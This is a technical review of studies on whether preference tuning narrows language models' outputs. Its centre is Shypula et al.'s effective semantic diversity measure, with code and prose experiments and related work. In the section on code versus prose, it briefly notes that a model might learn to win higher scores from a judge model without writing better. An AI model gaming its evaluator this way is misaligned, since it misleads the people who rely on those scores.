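# Preference tuning and output diversity: the effective semantic diversity results of Shypula et al.

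## Why preference tuning was thought to reduce diversity

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of several answers is better. Earlier studies had mostly concluded that it makes a model's answers more alike. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted only answers that are both good enough to use and different in meaning. They found that preference-tuned models often give more of these than the untuned models they were built from, although their good answers repeat one another more.

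### How a base model becomes a tuned one

A base model has learned only to predict text, so when it receives the first paragraph of a news story, it writes a second. It may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, because its training text contains examples of both. Developers usually start turning a base model into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further to predict text, this time on examples of good replies to requests.

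In the next stage, preference tuning, people or sometimes another model compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) or GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. Shypula and colleagues call all of these methods preference tuning, and they classify models trained with both DPO and PPO as PPO.

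The worry is that this training causes mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers when many would be acceptable. Suppose a user asks a model 32 times for a short story set in a lighthouse, and in 30 of the stories a lonely keeper rescues a stranger from a storm. The names and sentences differ, but nearly all the stories have the same plot. Giving the same answer 32 times to a question about the capital of Peru would not be mode collapse, since only one answer is right.

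An early description of the problem in language models is Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous writer janus about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Its original title ended with "due to RLHF". Janus then learned that OpenAI had probably not used RLHF on that model, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, says the model was instead fine-tuned on highly rated samples. It reports more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and some cases in which an RLHF model spread its probability over more options than a base model did.

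### Lexical, syntactic and neural diversity

Whether a batch of outputs is varied depends on what one compares. Here are two Python programs that add up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```python
def f(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        total += i
    return total
```

```python
def f(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

They look nothing alike, and they give the same result for every n from zero up.

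Lexical diversity is variety of word sequences. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or symbols, and a lexical measure is roughly the share of n-grams in a batch that are new rather than repeated. Shypula and colleagues use a version called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which removes a bias towards short outputs. The two programs have few n-grams in common, so they count as varied on a lexical measure. The measure would also register a difference between the first program and a copy with the variables renamed, even though both do the same thing when run.

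The paper measures syntactic diversity only for code. This measure parses each program into a tree of nested operations, replaces the variable names with standard ones, and compares pieces of the trees. The renamed copy now counts as a repeat, but the loop and the formula still count as different because their trees are different.

Neural diversity is measured by using a model to compare outputs. For code, an embedding model converts each program into a list of numbers, and the score reflects the average distance between the lists. For prose, a language model rates how dissimilar two texts are. Such a score could in principle reflect that both programs compute a sum, but this isn't guaranteed, because the score can mix wording, layout and subject.

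All three measures can also err in the other direction, by rating programs as similar when they behave differently. Changing `n + 1` to `n` in the loop makes the program stop one number early, so it returns a different total for every n above zero, but most of its n-grams and most of its tree stay the same. Only running the programs shows whether they do the same thing. None of the three measures reflects whether a program is useful.

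### The earlier evidence

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the effect of the reinforcement learning stage separately. They fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 7B on Reddit posts paired with summaries, then trained it with PPO, using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from the model before PPO and 16 from the model after it. They scored the variety of each batch of 16 in wording (with EAD), content (the average distance between sentence embeddings) and logic (how often sentences from the summaries contradict or imply one another). The PPO model's batches were much less varied in wording and content, but there was no meaningful difference in logic.

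The same team repeated the work with OPT, another family of base models, at five sizes, and found a very large gap. At the largest size, 6.7 billion parameters, EAD was 0.79 for the SFT model and 0.07 for the PPO model, and the content measure was 0.45 and 0.06. Sixteen word-for-word copies of one summary would score about one sixteenth, or 0.06, on EAD, so these PPO models were close to writing the same summary every time.

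Kirk and colleagues also compared single summaries of different posts. The gap between the LLaMA models was much smaller here, but they still took this gap as evidence that a PPO model tends to write in one style whatever the input.

The comparison starts from the SFT model, so it doesn't show whether a tuned model is less varied than its base model. The result is also limited to summarisation. In initial experiments on models that follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference, which they attributed to using measures designed for short outputs. GPT-4, used in place of human judges, rated the PPO model's summaries above the SFT model's, even though they were less varied. Kirk and colleagues present this as a trade-off between two separate scores and do not examine how much of the SFT model's extra variety consisted of good summaries.

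In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 people to write argumentative essays of around 300 words on topics such as what students should learn at school. (Padmakumar is also a coauthor of Shypula et al.) In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from the base model GPT3, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback. This gave 100 essays per condition, ten on each of ten topics. Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from either model, and the models contributed about a third of the text. The researchers then used gpt-3.5-turbo to reduce each essay to its key points.

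| Measure | Alone | With GPT3 (base) | With InstructGPT (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap of key points between essays on one topic | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Share of five-word sequences that are distinct | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.977 |
| Share of key points that are distinct (one of four cut-offs) | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.877 |

The differences are small, but on both key-point measures the InstructGPT essays differ significantly from both the GPT3 essays and the essays people wrote alone, which do not differ significantly from each other. Padmakumar and He's software recorded every keystroke, so they could also trace where the effect came from. When a writer asked for help, the five suggestions from InstructGPT overlapped with one another nearly twice as much as those from GPT3 (0.20 against 0.11). The sentences that people typed themselves did not become more alike. The loss of diversity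 therefore came from the model's text, and because that text was only a third of each essay, the table probably understates the effect.

This experiment compares a base model with a tuned one, but it cannot show which stage of tuning was responsible, because InstructGPT differs from GPT3 by all of them at once. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that samples from an RLHF model line up with one another throughout the text, most of all near the beginning and the end, while samples from a base model seldom do.

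### Why maximising reward should narrow a model

There is also a mathematical reason to expect collapse. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from the plain objective of reinforcement learning, which is to maximize the average reward of the model's outputs. Suppose the best answer to a request scores 10 and the next best 9.9. Giving the second answer lowers the average, so the optimum is to give the first every time, even if the rewards match human taste perfectly. Ties do not help much, because any division of probability among answers that share the top score is equally good, and *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that this includes putting all of it on one.

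Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and a coefficient β sets its weight. With the penalty in place the optimum is no longer a single answer. If π₀(x) is the probability that the starting model gives to answer x, and r(x) is the reward, the ideal tuned model gives x a probability proportional to

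π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

How much variety survives depends on β. Take two answers that the starting model finds equally likely, with rewards 0.1 apart. At β = 1, the tuned model should prefer the better one by about 1.1 to 1. At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used in their main experiments, the ratio is 7.4 to 1, and if the rewards are 0.5 apart, it is about 22,000 to 1. The judges' weak preference can thus become a near certainty in the model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms, where the optimal model nearly always picks one even though a reader has no strong preference between them. The same optimum applies to DPO, and *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a related collapse for GRPO, towards a few dominant correct answers.

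Kirk and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 1.0 and found that heavier penalties made the 16 summaries of a post more alike, and generally worse. The formula implies the opposite, that a heavier penalty should preserve more variety, and they do not explain the discrepancy. The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, and a real PPO run may stop short of that, so the theory is better evidence that collapse can happen than of how much a given model will collapse.

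### The objection from random text

Shypula and colleagues object to measuring diversity without regard to quality. Outputs made of random tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) would be useless, yet they would be about as diverse as text can be, since almost every n-gram would be new and almost every output unlike the last. Base models do not write random tokens, but they do write many programs that crash and stories that drift off topic, and a measure that ignores quality can count these failures as diversity. On this view, a tuned model might score lower partly because it produces fewer bad outputs.

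The objection is strongest against comparisons with base models. It is weaker against the results of Kirk and colleagues, whose SFT models had already learned to summarise. It can hardly explain an EAD of 0.07, because even if a summary is good, sixteen near-copies of it amount to only one distinct summary.

Shypula and colleagues propose effective semantic diversity, which measures how much outputs differ in meaning and either counts only outputs of sufficient quality or weights outputs by quality. They posted the first version of the paper in April 2025 and presented it at an ICLR workshop. That version covered only code and suggested natural language as a domain for later work. The paper then appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in 2025, and a revision of 26 February 2026 includes experiments on prose.

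The abstract changed between the workshop version and a later one, which affects what the paper can be cited for. In the workshop version, Shypula and colleagues wrote that preference-tuned models "exhibit reduced lexical and syntactic diversity" but produce greater effective semantic diversity. They attributed the gain to more high-quality outputs and ruled out greater variety among those outputs as the cause. They also drew a general distinction between form, which preference tuning makes less diverse, and content, which it does not. In the later abstract, they omit both the explanation and the distinction, and state more broadly that preference-tuned models are often less diverse by "diversity metrics that do not explicitly consider quality".

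The new wording fits the prose results, since lexical diversity in creative writing rose with preference tuning. The older sentence, which still appears with the workshop record, is true only for the code tasks.

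## How effective semantic diversity is measured

To count outputs that are both good enough and different in meaning, researchers need a test of quality and a test of sameness. Judging diversity would ordinarily take costly human raters, so Shypula, Li and colleagues studied code instead, as they explain in *Does Instruction Tuning Reduce Diversity?*, a workshop abstract from the same project. A computer can run a program to check both whether it works and what it does.

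### Programming tasks without a set goal

To measure semantic diversity, Shypula and colleagues needed programming tasks that let the model choose what to compute. In an ordinary exercise, such as sorting a list, all correct programs do the same thing and therefore have the same meaning.

Shypula et al. adapted 108 open-ended programming tasks from CodeNet, IBM's collection of programming problems. A CodeNet problem describes an input and states what to compute from it. The adapted version contains the input description, an example and the opening of a Python function called f, but omits the goal. For example, the prompt might specify only that the input is a whole number N from 1 to 10,000, "representing some quantity or size", and that f must finish within 30 seconds. The model can then write a function that prints the square of N, its digits in reverse, or anything else.

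To build the set, the researchers adapted one problem by hand and had GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o adapt more than 300 others, using the first as an example. They reviewed the results manually, kept 108, and corrected the models' many mistakes. Each task has at least ten test inputs, which come from CodeNet and from AlphaCode, a DeepMind project on contest programming. Where these sources supplied too few, the researchers generated more with a script.

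Each experiment combines one model with one of three prompts. The first prompt contains only the task. The second adds two short example programs, one that prints the square of a number and one that counts how many times a number can be halved before it drops to 1 or below. The third also asks the model to describe its function before writing it. The model writes 32 programs for each task, or 3,456 per experiment, and the researchers' software extracts each function and runs it on every test input.

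### What counts as valid, and as the same

A program is valid if it runs on all the test inputs without an error and gives an output. Even a function that prints 0 for every input meets this standard. The tasks have no right answer, so "valid" cannot mean "correct", and nobody checks whether a program is useful.

The meaning of a valid program is the list of its outputs on the test inputs, so two programs mean the same thing if their lists match exactly. A loop and a formula that both add up the numbers from 1 to n therefore have the same meaning, while a faulty loop that stops one number early has a different one. *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?* instead defines diversity by using language models to group programs by algorithm. Under that definition, the loop and the formula would presumably count as different. Grouping by algorithm suits exercises with a single right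 answer, because all correct programs for such an exercise produce the same outputs.

Two programs that differ only on untested inputs produce the same output list, so the measure treats them as the same. With as few as ten tests, this must sometimes happen. The opposite error seems more serious. A program that prints "Answer: 5" and one that prints "5" have different meanings under this definition, though no user would care. A model could get the highest possible score by writing 32 programs that each print a different fixed number. The objection from random text therefore applies to this measure too, though in a weaker form, because requiring programs to run excludes gibberish.

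As a check, Shypula et al. ran a second set of experiments in which they accepted a program only if it produced a list of fewer than 1,000 whole numbers, and they changed the prompts to tell the models so. This removed differences in labels and layout, although differences in arbitrary numbers still counted as diversity. The main findings held in these experiments.

The paper is also unclear about what the software records. The prompts tell the model to print its result and return nothing, but the appendix describes storing the function's return value and its type. The difference could matter in a few cases, because the number 5 and the text "5" look identical when printed but differ in type.

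### Counting meanings and comparing pairs

For most of the code experiments, the score for a task is a simple fraction (equation 2 in the paper):

effective semantic diversity = number of distinct meanings among the valid programs / K

K is the number of programs the model wrote, valid or not, and is always 32. Invalid programs add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator, so the score cannot exceed the share of programs that are valid.

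This fraction depends on the sample size. Suppose a model always writes valid programs and chooses evenly among 14 meanings. On average, 8 programs from it would contain about 6.3 distinct meanings, for a score of 0.78. A sample of 32 from the same model would contain about 12.7, for a score of 0.40, and a sample of 320 would score about 0.04, because the number of distinct meanings can't exceed 14 however large the sample is.

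That does no harm as long as every model writes 32 programs. It becomes a problem when the researchers compare the diversity of valid programs only, because one model may have 8 valid programs and another 28. For this comparison they use a pairwise score (equation 3), which averages a distance d over all pairs of programs. Among valid programs, d is 1 if the two meanings differ and 0 if they match (equation 4), so the score is the share of pairs that differ in meaning.

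To see why this works better, let π be the share of a model's valid programs that have a particular meaning. The chance that two programs drawn at random both have that meaning is π². Adding this up over all meanings gives the chance that the two programs match, so the chance that they differ is

1 − Σπ²

For the model with 14 equally likely meanings, that is 1 − 1/14, or 0.93. Shypula and colleagues prove that the pairwise score approaches this value as the sample grows. For independent samples, its expected value is the same at every sample size of two or more. Ecologists use the same quantity, a version of Simpson's index, to measure the diversity of species in a habitat.

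The pairwise score has its own weakness in that it barely changes near the top of the scale. A model with 28 equally likely meanings would score 0.96, compared with 0.93 for the model with 14.

The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. For example, suppose two models each write 32 programs for the same task. Model A produces 8 valid programs, all with different meanings. Model B produces 28 valid programs with 14 different meanings, two programs for each.

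A scores 8/32, or 0.25, on the fraction, and B scores 14/32, or 0.44. On the valid-only pairwise score, A gets 1.00 because no two of its valid programs match, and B gets 0.96 because 14 of its 378 pairs of valid programs match. B scores higher on the fraction because more of its programs are valid, but lower on the pairwise score because some of those valid programs repeat one another.

The right score depends on the use. B is the better choice for someone who wants as many different working programs as possible from 32 attempts, since it produces 14 and A produces 8. The valid-only score is more direct evidence about mode collapse because failed programs do not affect it. A model whose valid programs had become considerably less varied could still score higher on the fraction if it also produced valid programs much more often.

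### Pairs with one invalid program

When the batch still contains invalid programs, the pairwise formula also needs a value of d for pairs in which one program works and the other crashes. The paper gives two different values. Equation 4, as printed, sets d to 1, so the pair counts as diverse. The appendix on prose restates the definition and sets d to 0 if either output is invalid.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
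|---|---|---|
| Distinct valid meanings divided by 32 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Pairwise, valid programs only | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Pairwise, all 32 programs, mixed pair = 1 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| Pairwise, all 32 programs, mixed pair = 0 | 0.06 | 0.73 |

The appendix version must be the intended one. A model that wrote the same working program 16 times and 16 programs that crashed would score 0 under the appendix version but 0.52 under the printed equation, even though it produced only one distinct working program.

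The slip probably does not affect the reported results for code, because the fraction is not computed from pairs and the valid-only comparison removes all invalid programs before forming pairs. But anyone who reimplements the measure from equation 4 and applies it to whole batches would give models higher scores for failing about half the time.

### Scoring stories

A computer cannot run a story to find out what it means, so for prose a language model judges both quality and similarity. Shypula and colleagues took 100 prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas from Reddit. Their judge was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which they chose as a compromise between robustness and cost. It gives each story a quality score V between 0 and 1. It also rates how similar two stories are, for 32 randomly sampled pairs per prompt, since judging every pair would be expensive. The score for a pair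 of stories a and b (equation 5) is

V(a) × V(b) × (1 − similarity of a and b)

and the researchers average this over the sampled pairs.

In the appendix, they apply the method to three smaller sets: ten creative and ten argumentative prompts from the CoAuthor dataset, which Padmakumar and He had also used, and ten brainstorming prompts of their own. The judge marks the quality of a creative piece from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including relevance to the prompt, plot, control of grammar and originality. It rates similarity on two more, shared ideas and shared themes. Originality includes avoiding clichés, so a model that keeps returning to a stock plot can lose marks for both similarity and quality. The two judgements are therefore less separate than they appear in the formula.

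Unlike the code score, the prose score has no threshold, so a poor story still counts, but for less. Because V appears twice, quality has a large effect on the score. If the quality of every story rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the stories remain equally similar, the score increases by a factor of 2.25.

This choice can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model's stories all have quality 0.6 and an average dissimilarity of 0.45, while another's all have quality 0.9 and an average dissimilarity of 0.25. Under the paper's formula, the second model scores higher, with 0.20 against 0.16. If the formula used the square root of V(a) × V(b), so that quality counted once, the first model would score higher, with 0.27 against 0.23. Neither weighting is obviously right. A higher score on prose may therefore mean that the stories are better but more alike, which only separate figures for quality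 and similarity can show.

As a check, the appendix adds a version with cut-offs, which is closer to the measure for code. A pair of stories scores 1 if the judge rates both dissimilarity and quality above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The printed formula tests the quality of only one of the two stories, so a good story paired with a bad one could pass, though this may just be a mistake in the notation.

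### Why not use a simpler measure?

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) also found that measures of wording are unreliable on bad text. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, they compared diversity metrics on a task in which a model receives a few concepts, such as a dog and a ball, and writes sentences about an everyday situation that involves them. Metrics that compare the form of sentences consistently overestimated diversity and gave high scores even to randomly generated sentences. Metrics that compare content agreed better with diversity ratings, although those ratings also came from a language model.

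Measuring content instead of wording is not enough by itself. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024), Guo, Shang and Clavel argue that texts should meet a basic standard of quality before their semantic diversity is measured, because noise can raise the score. Shypula and colleagues found a similar problem with programs. When they used embeddings from CodeLlama, a language model for code, an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model consistently scored as more diverse than its tuned version, even though the base model wrote far more invalid programs. They also had GPT-4o-mini rate the similarity of programs, but its ratings closely followed the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and did not seem to reflect quality.

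These tests give good reason to include quality in the measure. They do not show how good an output must be or how much weight quality should have, and the code and prose scores differ on both points.

Shypula and colleagues see several advantages in using code rather than prose. It is clear what a valid program has done, whereas a judge's score of 0.7 is hard to interpret, and a model might learn to get higher scores from the judge without writing better. Running programs is also quick and inexpensive, while every judgement by a language model costs money, which is why the prose experiments rely on a sample of pairs. They also argue that a judge may be weaker than the future models whose writing it assesses, whereas a program either runs or crashes however capable the model that wrote it is.

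## What the result says about mode collapse

The phrase "mode collapse" covers at least four questions. How many distinct good outputs does a fixed number of samples contain? How varied are the good outputs? Are a model's outputs distributed like human answers? Do different models give the same answers?

A model can show one kind of mode collapse without showing another. Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models usually produce a larger number of distinct, good outputs than base models do from the same number of samples. They also found that valid programs from preference-tuned models repeat one another more than those from SFT models, but this comparison covered only code and did not include base models. They collected no human answers and scored each model separately, so their experiments do not test whether models match the spread of human answers or whether different models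 converge on the same answers.

### Why the number of samples matters

Suppose that a share p of a model's outputs is valid, and that the valid ones fall evenly into M meanings. Each sample then has a chance of p/M of having any particular meaning, and the chance that n samples all miss that meaning is (1 − p/M)^n. The expected number of distinct valid meanings is therefore

M[1 − (1 − p/M)^n]

In a hypothetical comparison, model C writes valid programs only 25% of the time but chooses among 1,000 meanings, while model D writes them 90% of the time but chooses among only 20.

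| Samples | Distinct valid meanings, model C | Distinct valid meanings, model D |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 32 | 8 | 15 |
| 80 | 20 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 221 | 20 |

At 32 samples, the number used in the paper's experiments, D has almost twice as many distinct valid outputs as C, but C has the higher valid-only pairwise score. This matches the pattern in the paper. C's pairwise score is higher at any sample size, at 0.999 against 0.95, but D's lead in distinct valid outputs doesn't last. C catches up at about 80 samples and has eleven times as many at 1,000.

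The published results don't show whether real base models would overtake tuned ones in this way, because every experiment stopped at 32 programs per task. Shypula and colleagues raise a similar issue about small and large models. They recommend checking whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner than others as the number of samples grows.

The comparison also depends on how much effort it takes to discard bad outputs. Someone who has to read all 32 outputs gets about 15 usable ideas from D and 8 from C. But if a computer can discard the failures easily, that person could draw 115 samples from C, keep the 29 or so that work, and find about 28 different meanings among them. The 29 valid programs from D would have only about 15. This takes 83 extra samples, which may be a small burden. The paper's favourable result therefore matters most where outputs are hard to check, as with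 fiction, although its evidence is firmest for code, which is easy to check.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found a reversal of this kind between two tuned models, Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, Think solved 87.7% with one attempt per exercise and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Think solved 95.7% and Instruct solved 98.2%. They attribute the reversal to repetition, since further samples from a model whose outputs vary little add few new solutions. They also cite earlier work on reasoning problems in which base models overtook models trained by reinforcement learning once both had many attempts.

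### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint, or saved copy, after each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summarisation, programming, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics. They drew 16 outputs per prompt and measured the average distance between the outputs' sentence embeddings, regardless of quality.

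The checkpoints belong to three training lines that start from the same base model. In the Think line, SFT used about 2.3 million worked-out answers from only two other models. The Instruct line started from the Think SFT checkpoint and continued with data from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

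| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Base model's diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks. In the Think line, the whole net loss came from SFT, before preference tuning began. In the Instruct line, DPO removed much more diversity than in the Think line, apparently because more was left to remove. For these models, preference tuning therefore does not explain the entire difference between a base model and a finished assistant. RL-Zero kept most of its diversity but solved only 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

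Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Karouzos and colleagues checked whether this format was responsible. They made the model skip the reasoning and answer directly. Its accuracy fell on most tasks, but its answers hardly became more varied.

Base models might look more diverse because they make more mistakes, so Shypula et al. measured the drop in diversity from the base model on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all outputs and among correct outputs only. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable constraints on the form of an answer, 83% of the drop remained among correct outputs. The share was 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on the programming exercises in MBPP, and less than 10% on HumanEval. Mistakes therefore account for nearly all of the lost diversity on HumanEval but very little of it on IFEval.

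These results agree with the finding of Shypula and colleagues that valid outputs become more alike, but they are not a replication of it. Under the measure Shypula and colleagues used, all correct solutions to an MBPP exercise would count as having the same meaning, so the narrowing in the MBPP results was in how the programs were written or the method they used.

The narrowing makes majority voting, a common way to improve accuracy, less useful. Sampling 16 answers and taking the most frequent one added 24 percentage points on GSM8K for the base model but only 0.4 for Think. Much of that difference must arise because Think was already at 93% and had little room to improve. An algebra test gives a fairer comparison, because RL-Zero and Think without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared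 with 7 for Think without its reasoning.

Karouzos and colleagues also found that stories became more varied in wording but less varied in content. They used WritingPrompts, from which Shypula and colleagues took their 100 story ideas. Lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while embedding diversity, which measures variety in content, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model preferred the tuned model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

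That is compatible with a higher effective semantic diversity score, because quality counts twice in the prose score. If quality rose by a factor of about 1.64, for example from 0.5 to 0.82, it would offset the fall in dissimilarity. This is only a rough guide because the two papers measure dissimilarity differently, but a rise of that size is plausible when a base model's stories are often incoherent.

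In their survey of earlier work, Karouzos and colleagues cite Shypula and colleagues for the finding that preference-tuned models "retain higher diversity among high-quality outputs". But in the valid-only comparison for code, preference-tuned models produce more high-quality outputs than SFT models, and those outputs are less varied. The mistake is easy to make because Shypula and colleagues define effective semantic diversity as "diversity among outputs that meet quality thresholds". The same survey cites West and Potts (2025) for the finding that base models produce more diverse outputs.

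### What the training objective predicts

When people disagree, the ideal tuned model can give the majority's answer far more often than the share of people who prefer it, because the formula for that model multiplies the starting probability of an answer by exp(r/β). *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* considers a population in which 80% prefer one answer and 20% another. The usual reward model gives these answers rewards that differ by log(80/20), or log 4. With β = 0.1, the formula turns this difference into a ratio of 4 to the power of 10, or about a million to one. If the starting model gave both answers equal probability, the ideal tuned model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

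This argument is about the spread of human answers, so it doesn't conflict with a finding about how many good outputs a model produces. It also assumes that the 20% hold a real minority view. The paper acknowledges that some disagreement is only noise, in which case favouring the majority can improve the model. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data for its experiments, and much of that may have been error.

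GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same formula to compare any two answers. The ratio of their probabilities after ideal training is

(ratio before training) × exp(difference in reward/β)

If both answers have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the ratio does not change, whatever β is. This is usual in mathematics, where a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Ideal training makes right answers more common overall, but a right answer that was a hundred times rarer than another right answer stays a hundred times rarer.

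In the invented models above, such training raises p without changing the mix of valid meanings. It would therefore increase the number of distinct valid outputs in a small sample, as Shypula and colleagues observed, but would not make the valid outputs more alike. They also observed more repetition among valid programs, so something else must contribute. One candidate is unequal rewards, because a model trained with a small β will almost always choose an output over one with a slightly lower reward. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common.

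Real training can also narrow a model more than the ideal solution would. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. In all but one of the runs with ordinary KL penalties, the model ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which had been more likely from the start. The formula predicts that the ratio between the two answers stays the same, so it cannot explain this collapse by itself.

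Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer an explanation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. In their analysis, the push training gives an answer equals the answer's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Of two equally good answers, the more common one therefore gets the bigger push and becomes more common still. The effect weakens as wrong answers disappear, because the average reward then approaches the reward for a right answer. To counter this effect, they propose dividing each reward by how often the answer occurs.

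GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different remedy, which adjusts the rewards so that all answers above a quality threshold should end up equally likely. They tested it on a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model with creative questions. Ordinary GRPO raised lexical diversity from 0.41 to 0.50 and lowered embedding diversity from 0.22 to 0.19, while the average number of distinct answers barely changed (4.01 before, 3.96 after). The better of two versions of their method averaged 4.62 distinct answers and also scored higher than GRPO on a separate reward model. So reinforcement learning need not reduce the number of distinct answers, even though the standard objective does little to preserve them.

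### Comparisons with human answers

A model may give more distinct good outputs than its base model and still give far fewer than a group of people would. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, tested 20 tuned models on 1,100 requests that have many acceptable answers, such as naming a capital city in Africa or recommending a car. They drew ten answers per request and trained a classifier to group answers a user would consider equivalent, such as the same story told with different names. The classifier agreed with human labels 79% of the time.

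GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 distinct answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. GPT-4o named the same Toyota all five times it was asked for the best car of 2023. On the 100 requests that eight of the researchers also answered, their answers varied more than those of most leading models, although all eight worked or studied at one university. Three leading models roughly matched the human variety when the researchers showed each model its previous answers and asked for a different one, so these models could produce other answers but seldom did so unprompted.

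*NoveltyBench* includes no base models, so it cannot contradict the claim that tuned models do better than base models. One of its results supports counting quality when measuring diversity. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers, 6.74, but scored only 2.81 out of 10 on a combined measure of novelty and quality, below GPT-4o's 3.27.

Findings on model size conflict somewhat. Shypula and colleagues found slightly higher effective semantic diversity in larger models. In *NoveltyBench*, the combined score fell with size in the Gemma 2 family, from 4.63 at 2 billion parameters to 3.77 at 27 billion, and showed no consistent trend among the Llama models. The difference may come from the tasks, since small models can easily name a capital city but have difficulty writing any valid program from a description of the input.

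In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared model output with the kind of human writing the models probably learned from. For each of 100 easy programming problems, they took at least 20 correct solutions from each model and 20 correct human solutions. The solutions from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet used a narrower range of algorithms and resembled one another far more closely than the human solutions did. Because every solution was correct, errors cannot explain the difference.

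The same researchers also had models review 742 books and scored how positive the reviews were. The average score was above 0.95 out of 1 for 2.8% of books when humans wrote the reviews, 5.9% with the base model Llama 2, 44.7% with Vicuna, which is Llama 2 after SFT, and 82.1% with Llama 2 Chat, which had also gone through RLHF. These results are consistent with tuned models producing more distinct good outputs, since 32 reviews can all praise a book and still make 32 different points.

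Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) also report, in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, that alignment reduces the conceptual diversity of language models. Shypula and colleagues group this paper with research on whether models reflect whole human populations. They consider it still unclear how failing to reflect them affects a model's ability to produce varied and useful content.

Tuned models can also be more varied than people. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divided the average similarity between two model answers to the same prompt by the same average for human answers. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too diverse. They tested four instruction-tuned models on opinion surveys and on CodeNet, the collection from which Shypula and colleagues adapted their tasks. On the surveys,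 three of the four models were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On CodeNet, where the measure compares the structure of programs, both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models were too diverse.

The excess diversity of the Qwen models may come partly from errors. The human programs had all passed CodeNet's checks, whereas the models' programs only had to be readable as Python. Skobelev and colleagues also did not isolate the effect of preference tuning, so their results neither support nor contradict those of Shypula and colleagues. However, they show that more diversity is not always closer to the human level. Further SFT on enough human answers moved the models towards a ratio of 1, whether they started above or below it.

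In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether models can still express a view on request after training has disfavoured it. They used SFT, DPO and RLHF to train models towards one side of disagreements about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, which the researchers call default collapse. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they no longer recognised which answer expressed it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of this ability.

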